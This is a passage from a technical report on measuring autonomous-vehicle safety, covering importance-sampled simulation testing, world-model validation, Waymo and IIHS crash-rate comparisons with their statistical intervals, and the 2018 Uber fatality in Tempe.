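P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · c(x)

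The right-hand side is an average over drives in the altered traffic, in which each crash counts for w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. After n runs, the estimate is the sum of the crashes' weights divided by n. If the altered traffic makes a driver 100 times more likely to cut in, a resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash. When a drive contains several altered actions, their weights multiply.

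Suppose the natural probability of a crash is one in a million per run. The relative error of a simple count is about 1/√(nP), where n is the number of runs and P is the probability of a crash, so an error of 10% requires 100 crashes, or about 100 million runs. If the altered traffic produces a crash once in 100 runs, and every crash has a weight of 1/10,000, then 10,000 runs also give about 100 crashes. The estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) ÷ 10,000, which is again one in a million, with the same 10% error but a ten-thousandth of the runs.

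In practice, the weights are unequal. The variance of a single run is

E[w(x)² c(x)] − P²

where the average is over the altered traffic. Because the weights are squared, a few crashes with large weights can make the estimate very noisy.

The method underestimates the crash rate if the altered traffic never produces a kind of crash that happens in natural traffic. Suppose the true rate is 1 crash per million runs, and 30% of crashes involve a child running out between parked cars. If the altered traffic contains no such child, the estimate will settle at 0.7 per million. More runs will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure, and nothing in the results will show that it is wrong.

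A kind of crash that the altered traffic produces too rarely is almost as big a problem. If the child runs out and causes a crash in 3 of every 10 million natural runs but only 1 of every 10 million altered ones, the crash has a weight of 3. A test of 10,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of missing it, and a single occurrence raises the estimate to about 300 times the true rate. When an importance-sampling test goes wrong, it therefore usually makes the car look slightly too safe, and very occasionally far too dangerous.

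### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a network to select which behaviour to make more common. In their simulator, the surrounding vehicles normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

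The network's reward for each drive is

−c(x) · w(x) · w_b(x)

where w is the weight under the traffic the network is learning to produce, and w_b the weight under the fixed traffic that supplies the training data. The average of this reward is minus the first term of the variance above. The network therefore learns to make the estimate precise, which is a different task from causing as many crashes as possible.

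Ordinary reinforcement learning makes little progress here because nearly all simulated driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from it. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the time steps when no crash is close and joins the rest together. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on the simpler task of causing crashes by controlling the eight nearest vehicles. Dense reinforcement learning succeeded after discarding 99.3% of the time steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning never improved.

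For the main experiments, they counted how many runs it took to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 400 m of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated car, 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated car, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
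| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

In the last two tests, a real Lincoln saloon running the open-source driving program Autoware drove round an empty track while a computer fed it virtual traffic.

On the two-lane highway, the altered traffic raised the crash probability about 20,000-fold, from 1.58 in 10 million runs to 3.2 in 1,000. With equal weights, the number of runs needed would have fallen by the same factor, to about 9,400. Because the weights were unequal, the test needed ten times as many, which was still far fewer than unaltered traffic would have required. The track results deserve more caution because they rest on only 117 runs. A type of crash that the altered traffic produced once in 1,000 runs would have only an 11% chance of appearing in 117.

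Feng and colleagues also tried a version that trained on data from the traffic it was currently learning to produce. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. An increase in crashes during training therefore doesn't show that a test will estimate the crash rate accurately.

The paper calls its estimates unbiased, meaning that they have the same expected value as a test in the simulator's natural traffic. The method produces these estimates thousands of times faster, but it keeps the simulator's errors. If simulated drivers brake more promptly than real ones, the accelerated test will reproduce that error. Feng and colleagues also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not factors such as weather.

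### A driving test for driverless cars

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from much the same group, builds these methods into a proposed two-test examination by an independent body. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test and checks skills such as responding to a car that cuts in. Examiners grade the difficulty of each situation by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard people brake in recorded traffic. They leave out trivial and hopeless cases and run each of the others three times, and the car fails a skill if it collides even once. The Driving Intelligence Test then puts the car in continuous simulated traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate.

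*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills tested. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it hit one in 79% of runs in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. It also collided in 71% of runs in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. Over some 3,500 simulated laps of a test town, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the study's human rate of 3 per million miles.

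The laps also exposed specific faults. At one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering car and then froze. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

On the physical track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 was tested on two of the skills, with a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child stepping into the road. It passed all ten cases, but even if they were a random sample of such encounters, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers meant the session to show that outsiders could test a commercial car without access to its software.

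### How well the simulated traffic matched real traffic

Liu and colleagues checked their simulator by running simulated human drivers in the test town. These drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records, and the mix of crash types also resembled the real one.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulator was tuned to produce it. According to Part I, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, to represent distraction, misjudgement or sleepiness. Liu and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of these errors, ran the simulation, compared the frequency of each crash type with real statistics and adjusted again until the two agreed. The evidence would be stronger if the simulator, tuned on one city, had predicted the crash rate of another.

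The program that alters the traffic has no information about the car under test, so it decides which actions are dangerous by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash. When a moment looks harmless for a human, the surrounding vehicles behave naturally. A fault that makes the car crash in situations people find easy will therefore appear no more often than it would in ordinary traffic.

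The tests of Autoware also bypassed its perception software and supplied the exact position of every object, so the crash rate excludes any accident that would begin with a failure to detect something.

Even if the simulator overstated Autoware's crash rate tenfold, Autoware would still crash 100 times as often as people do. A roughly accurate simulator is enough to identify a very bad driver, but it would have to be far more accurate to show that a good driverless car is 20% safer than a human, since a 20% error in the simulated traffic could account for the whole difference.

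### Searching for failures

Many engineers use simulators for a simpler purpose: to find out how a car can fail. They search for crashes without weighting them by how likely they are, much as the attackers did against KataGo. This produces a list of faults but no estimate of how often they occur.

A search that rewards only collisions will find many that are weak evidence of a fault in the tested car. In one example from Feng and colleagues, three vehicles boxed in the tested car and together caused a crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a collision is evidence of a fault only if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. International vehicle rules contain a mathematical model of such a driver, with a set reaction delay and braking response. The researchers trained an attacking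 vehicle to cause collisions that this model driver would have avoided.

By that standard, the tested software was responsible for 88.7% of the resulting collisions, about twice the share for the best rival method. The figure changed to 79.7% and 97.1% with two other models of the reference driver. It also fell to 57.5% at roundabouts, perhaps because the reference driver can only brake, and braking resolves fewer conflicts between vehicles on curved paths.

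Artificial crashes also tend to unfold differently from real ones, in which drivers usually notice the danger and brake before impact. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, found that in two earlier crash generators the attacking vehicles mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. A car trained or tested against them would be preparing for drivers who are trying to hit it. Their own program, CrashSim, finds a reconstructed real crash that suits the scene and uses the timing of its movements to guide the artificial one. CrashSim reproduced real braking and the real mix of crash types more closely, and they used it to build more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes.

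### Replaying fatal crashes

Engineers can also start from real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then simulated each one with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

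When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided all 52 crashes. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of 39 crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining cases, another vehicle hit it from behind. The second result is more informative, because software that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start many of the crashes that speeding or drunk drivers cause.

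These crashes are free of the artificial behaviour that spoils many searches. But the sample includes only occasions when humans failed, so the study measures how many of those deaths Waymo's software might have prevented. It cannot show whether the software would have crashed and caused new deaths on some of the vast number of trips that human drivers completed in Chandler without a fatal crash.

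### World models and the circularity problem

Reconstruction can only cover events that have already happened. Waymo (2026) introduced a world model to simulate events that its cars have rarely or never encountered. Its examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lorry facing the wrong way and an elephant. The model adapts Genie 3, a general video simulator from Google DeepMind, to generate camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, move other road users or describe a scene in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what the car's own sensors would have recorded, or replay a real drive to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead when it gave way.

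Waymo argues that most simulators in the industry are trained only on the developer's own road recordings, whereas Genie was trained on a far wider range of video. This is an advantage for showing a car unfamiliar objects. But the announcement includes no measurements of how accurately the model predicts rare events. A simulated elephant may look convincing even if it, or the traffic around it, doesn't move as it would in reality.

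A learned simulator is itself a learned system, so using one to show that a car is reliable raises the question of whether the simulator is reliable. The simulator needs to be most accurate about crashes, but its training data contain very few of them.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested how often two existing world models, Vista and GEM, generate a collision when the real drive ended in one. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of collisions and gave each model the view half a second before impact, along with the car's actual path. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In the others, the car strayed from the path it had been given, the gap to the vehicle ahead stopped closing, or a van faded from view. These models learn from recordings that nearly always end safely, even when they begin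 dangerously, so the videos they generate tend to end safely too.

The researchers then trained a model on routine driving and about 6,200 clips of real crashes, and it generated a collision in 86% of the same cases. They also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart and had each model choose between braking and continuing by generating the outcome of both. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model chose to brake every time and Vista only 30% of the time. There were just six trials, but they used real camera images from a vehicle that neither model had trained on.

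This correction makes world models much more useful for comparing two actions, but it doesn't make them suitable for measuring a crash rate. On routine clips from the same dashcam collection, the new model generated a false collision 8% of the time. On a standard set of urban driving, no model did so more than 1% of the time. Suppose the false rate is 1% and a real crash occurs in one clip in a million. A million simulated clips would then contain about 10,000 false crashes and one real one. By the rule of three, engineers would need three million routine clips without a false collision to show that the false rate is below one in a million. The researchers in this study judged each video by eye, which would be impractical for that many clips.

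The circularity is only partial, because a developer can check a simulator against thousands of recorded human crashes before its own car has had any. This can show that simulated vehicles skid, brake and collide realistically, but not that the simulator reproduces failures peculiar to driverless cars, such as a camera misreading a reflection. For those failures, as with robots, engineers need paired tests in simulation and in reality.

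### What simulated mileage is worth

Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. Sifakis objects that such totals alone are weak evidence of safety. A billion miles on an empty motorway would reveal almost nothing about a busy junction. Conventional software has coverage measures, such as the share of a program's branches that the tests have run, but nobody has an equivalent for traffic. There are also too many possible situations to list. For example, twenty road layouts, ten kinds of weather and light, and three nearby vehicles, each with 25 combinations of position and speed, would already give about three million cases.

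A car that copes with a crowded junction may still fail at a quiet one, so testing only the most difficult cases is not enough. Sifakis cites experiments in which AI drivers failed in simpler versions of situations they had handled. This is a serious problem for the Behavioral Competency Test, which treats each passed case as evidence about similar ones. In the worked example in Part I, the examiners assumed no chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case, so their reported confidence depends on an assumption that Sifakis rejects. Autoware's results suggest that failures can be confined to a narrow range of conditions. It collided in only 7 of 273 unprotected left turns, and a shorter test could have missed them all.

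Developers of accelerated tests can answer part of this objection well. They can estimate a crash rate without a complete list of situations if the simulated traffic produces each one with the right probability, just as a pollster who samples at random doesn't need to interview every kind of voter. Liu and colleagues add that continuous traffic generates combinations nobody thought to list, including the one that froze Autoware at the roundabout. Waymo argues that a car should encounter the rarest hazards in simulation long before it encounters them on the road.

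The reply depends on events being as likely in the simulated traffic as they are on real roads. A developer could test this by publishing a predicted crash rate before its cars enter a new city, then comparing it with the actual rate. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, checking the prediction to within 20% would take roughly 50 million miles of driving if the cars crashed about as often as human drivers. That is feasible for a company whose fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles by February 2026, but a predicted death rate would take far too long to check.

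## Crash records of driverless fleets

Crash records come from real traffic, so they avoid the simulation gap, but a fair human comparison is hard to find. Waymo has the longest record. Its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, the latest month in its published data. Per million miles, they had 0.67 crashes that caused any injury, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

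### Waymo's record by city and type of crash

The expected figures in the last column show how many serious crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1 (9.5) |
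| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 2 (33) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 (10) |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 (3.6) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 (1.9) |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 3 (58) |

The serious-injury counts follow from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes. For example, 55 fewer crashes and a 94.8% reduction imply 58 expected crashes and three actual ones.

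The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 2 injury crashes that involved no other road user, compared with 72. The percentage reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88, compared with 169 expected).

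In most of Waymo's rear-end crashes, the Waymo was probably the car in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal crash reports from all driverless operators with a national sample of human crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, a driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers as a group the two are equally common, since every such crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so its rate includes many caused by other drivers, which its software can only partly prevent. Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off a car in Austin.

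### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers in comparable conditions. To estimate this rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's record covers only its own car in each collision, so it should be compared with the rate per driver. Nationally in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Earlier sections used the national figure of about 2 per million miles, which counts crashes. Comparing that figure with Waymo's rate would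 make Waymo's cars look worse than they are.

Waymo then adjusts for location, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts. If w is the share of Waymo's miles driven in an area and h is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

Σ w h

summed over all areas. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 5. If residents do only 30% of theirs there, the unadjusted city average is 2.5, which would make Waymo look half as good.

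The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's injury rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo does not adjust the serious-injury benchmark. It counts one of its own crashes as serious only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, the same definition used in the human data.

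Minor crashes are much harder to compare. Waymo (2025) explained that under federal rules changed in June 2025, an operator must still report trivial damage if its car hit something, but no longer has to if another vehicle hit its car. No database of human drivers' crashes uses this rule, so Waymo dropped its comparison that included crashes of every severity.

Waymo can't adjust the comparison for time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages. The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. That is appropriate for testing whether Waymo improves on today's traffic, but a careful, sober driver would be a harder standard. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo cites research with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars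 from model years 2018 to 2021.

Empty cars are a more serious complication, because they have nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In one comparison, Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of human drivers' crashes. The share was 44% among driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars affect the average severity of crashes, but they cannot explain most of the fall in crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent than the benchmark.

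### How much three serious crashes can show

Three is a small number, so the true rate of serious crashes could be well above or below the observed one. The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. Let μ be the number of serious crashes that Waymo's cars would have on average over this distance. The exact 95% interval runs from the value of μ at which three or more crashes would have only a 2.5% chance to the value at which three or fewer would:

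1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025, which gives μ = 0.62

e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025, which gives μ = 8.77

Dividing the interval by the 58 expected crashes puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the interval to include the human rate, and none of the adjustments above is that large.

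The count may still rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. In June 2026 an SUV hit a Waymo at high speed while the Waymo was stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to a federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If this crash were counted as a fourth serious one, the interval for the reduction would be 82% to 98%. Even with ten serious crashes, the reduction would be at least 68%.

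The figures for individual cities are much less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 there. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of recording none.

### The insurance institute's comparison

Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the figures for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, instead removed from the driverless figures the crashes that a human driver would not have reported (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

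Three researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, leaving 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736 involving several companies. They then read the operators' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

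Only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Its cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The table's intervals for single cities use the same Poisson method as above.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles | Difference from human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
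| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 million | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |
| All | 64 | 50.0 million | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |

The Austin result is almost uninformative because human drivers would also have had about two crashes over that distance. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, according to its own data. The overall figure also holds up, at 67%, when each city's human crash rate is weighted by Waymo's mileage there.

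The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which incidents a person would report. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the sample. Counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 clearly reportable ones would put Waymo 88% below it. But Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 140 of the 308 incidents they excluded. Police were involved in 16% of the rejected incidents and 68% of the clearly reportable ones, which suggests that the researchers' judgements were reasonable.

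In San Francisco, the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate there only 35% lower than human drivers', while Waymo now reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the difference is that the 35% includes crashes without injuries, and for injury crashes alone the institute's figures give a reduction of about 76%. The human benchmarks also differ, at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the institute's study and 6.71 in Waymo's. The institute used the whole urban area, including surrounding places such as Oakland, although Waymo was driving mainly in the city itself. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would lower its benchmark only to about 4.6, so location probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Waymo's adjustment is sensible, but it has a very large effect. Even against the institute's lower benchmark,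 Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower.

The institute's results also resemble those of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers that covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. The researchers found significantly fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than the human benchmarks, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The institute found a smaller reduction of 61% for junction-type collisions of all severities.

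The agreement between the two studies is good evidence that the result does not depend on one way of handling unreported crashes. It is weaker evidence as a replication, because the studies cover mostly the same miles and both rely on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports.

The operator's wording can also affect how others classify a crash. Jang used a language model to code the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang attributes the errors to how operators described the crashes. The institute's researchers may have been harder to mislead, but they read the same kind of text.

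### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles.

That figure is the number of people killed per mile, whereas Waymo's record counts how often its own cars were involved in crashes. A closer comparison is with the institute's data from four cities, where human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about six times over the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

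Waymo's three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so between zero and three were fatal, unless a case is still awaiting its police report. If none were fatal, the 95% interval would run from 0 to 3.7 fatal crashes, putting Waymo's fatal-crash rate at least 38% below the human rate. If all three were, its rate could be anywhere from a tenth to about one and a half times the human rate. The record can therefore rule out a rate several times the human one, but it does not establish that Waymo's rate is lower.

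Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving highly automated vehicles in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. Human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes, on average, over Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 33% chance of having none.

A single event can also change the estimate considerably. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas was not among the five areas, and the death came after the period the data cover. But a similar crash in one of those areas would count against Waymo even though another driver started it, just as it would count against a human driver in the Waymo's place.

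More driving will settle the question only slowly. In its previous release, Waymo said its cars covered more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, driving the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% reduction in deaths would take over 50 years. A larger fleet or a larger reduction would shorten that time.

### Tesla and supervised driving

A comparable record does not exist for Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system can steer, brake and change lanes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. A crash rate for such a system measures the software and the driver together. Roughly,

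crash rate = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to correct

Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its supervising drivers correct 99.9% of these errors. Another makes one every million miles and its drivers correct 90%. Both crash once in 10 million miles, but without a driver the first would crash every 10,000 miles. A supervised system can therefore go a long way between crashes even if its software would be very dangerous alone.

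IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that drivers supervising an automated system lose attention because the task is monotonous, and that many trust the technology too much. The system's errors and the driver's lapses may therefore coincide more often than multiplying their separate rates would suggest. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for information in confusing situations, but they have no human driver ready to brake.

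The safety of Teslas driving without a supervisor is hard to judge because data is missing. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not how many miles they drive or whether a person was supervising. Without mileage, ten crashes could be a very good record or a very bad one. Teoh and colleagues found that other operators publish no mileage or only very limited figures. Nearly all the crash descriptions the researchers read had some information removed, and operators had withheld a few entirely.

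Jang compares the shares of different crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But these types could be a small share of a company's crashes and still happen more often per mile than they do with human drivers, if the company's vehicles crashed often enough in other ways. Waymo accounted for at least 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison, so the results are weak evidence about other companies.

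Waymo's crash figures are a poor guide to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's in San Francisco, although Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles and Waymo about a million.

### Motorways, new cities and new software

The benchmark covers only surface streets, so it leaves out a problem that Waymo found on motorways in 2026. In April six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, the software had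 failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo again restricted motorway driving and recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive there without a human driver. It began updating their software on 16 June and resumed motorway driving on 25 June. The recall report describes no collisions, so even a crash record that included motorways might not have revealed the fault.

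Seven failures in one day also show a weakness in the Poisson calculation, which assumes that crashes are independent. Human drivers mostly make separate mistakes, but thousands of Waymos run the same software and can make the same mistake at the same road layout. The surface-street record could therefore change more suddenly than its narrow interval suggests.

The data also combine every version of the software. About 79% of the miles date from after January 2025, so the average mostly reflects recent versions, but a dangerous update would still not show up in it for some time. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars have about 2.7 injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that to 5.4, a week with five or more crashes would not be proof of the change, because about one week in seven would have that many at the original rate. Serious crashes occur about once every 23 weeks at this mileage,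 so it could take years to notice that their rate had doubled.

A similar problem arises when Waymo expands to a new city. The five areas in the record, which include Phoenix and Los Angeles, get almost no snow, so the record offers no direct evidence about how Waymo's cars perform on snowy roads. A good record in five areas is a reason for optimism about a sixth, but the first miles there rely on that general confidence because there is no local record yet.

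### Evidence that comes after release

Nobody had this evidence when Waymo first put driverless taxis on public roads. Pedestrians and other drivers shared the risk while the company collected the evidence, and most had no say. If it takes a record of hundreds of millions of miles to justify trusting the cars, people who encountered them during the first million were exposed to them before that trust was justified.

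One argument for early release is that a small fleet can do only limited harm. From 2020 to 2022, Waymo's cars drove about 930,000 driverless miles. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 0.2 serious crashes and 3.5 injury crashes over the same distance. Had the cars been ten times as dangerous, they would have had about two serious crashes and 35 injury crashes, enough injuries to reveal the danger before the fleet grew. By this estimate, early release exposed the public to a modest risk and made a large reduction in injuries possible later.

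This argument is strong for ordinary crashes, because they give a warning while the fleet is still small. It is weaker for rare failures, which may first appear after the fleet has expanded. Waymo's cars drove 9.1 million miles in 2023, about ten times their total for the previous three years. Under the confidence bootstrapping formula of Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who had begun with 80% confidence that the software was free of faults that could cause a fatal crash would have had to accept up to a 15% chance of such a crash during 2023. The figure worked out earlier for a threefold step was 10%.

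Waymo also cites a RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This supports releasing a car already known to be slightly safer, but whether a car is safer is still in doubt before its release. Waymo says it answers that question with a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use.

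Gradual release also depends on someone noticing trouble before the next expansion. IIHS president David Harkey said the present federal data are not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring operators to report mileage by month, location and whether a person was supervising. Until then, outsiders can check a company's expansion only if it volunteers its mileage, as Waymo does.

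## What individual failures on the road revealed

A fleet's crash record doesn't explain why crashes happened, and it omits dangerous behaviour that hurt nobody. Investigations of individual failures can fill both gaps. Three American cases are well documented: an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a driverless taxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged another in 2023, and Waymo cars have driven past stopped school buses since 2025.

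### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a marked crossing. The road was dry and lit, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. At 40 mph, the car was then about 100 metres away, some four times the distance it needed to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and it did not account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. *Blind Spot*, an article in a machine-learning newsletter, explains that each change of classification reset the tracking system. The software therefore lost the record of her movement, which it needed to predict that she would walk into the car's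 path.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round the pedestrian as if she were standing still. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Full braking from that moment could have cut the car's speed to roughly 10 mph, but Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because those functions behaved erratically. The system alerted the supervisor about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

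The supervisor was watching a video on a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of supervisors in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, gave the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's oversight. Uber had relied on one person doing a monotonous job as the only safeguard against a known weakness in its software.

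Earlier testing could probably have found the fault. People often cross streets away from crossings, and Uber could have staged the scene on a closed track with a dummy and a bicycle. A simulator that supplied the exact identity and position of every object, as in the tests of Autoware, would not have revealed the changing labels.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds earlier. Uber had revised the software after studying this crash, so the claim is weak evidence about how it would respond to other pedestrians. The NTSB recommended requiring companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to submit safety assessments to NHTSA.

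### Cruise's taxi in San Francisco

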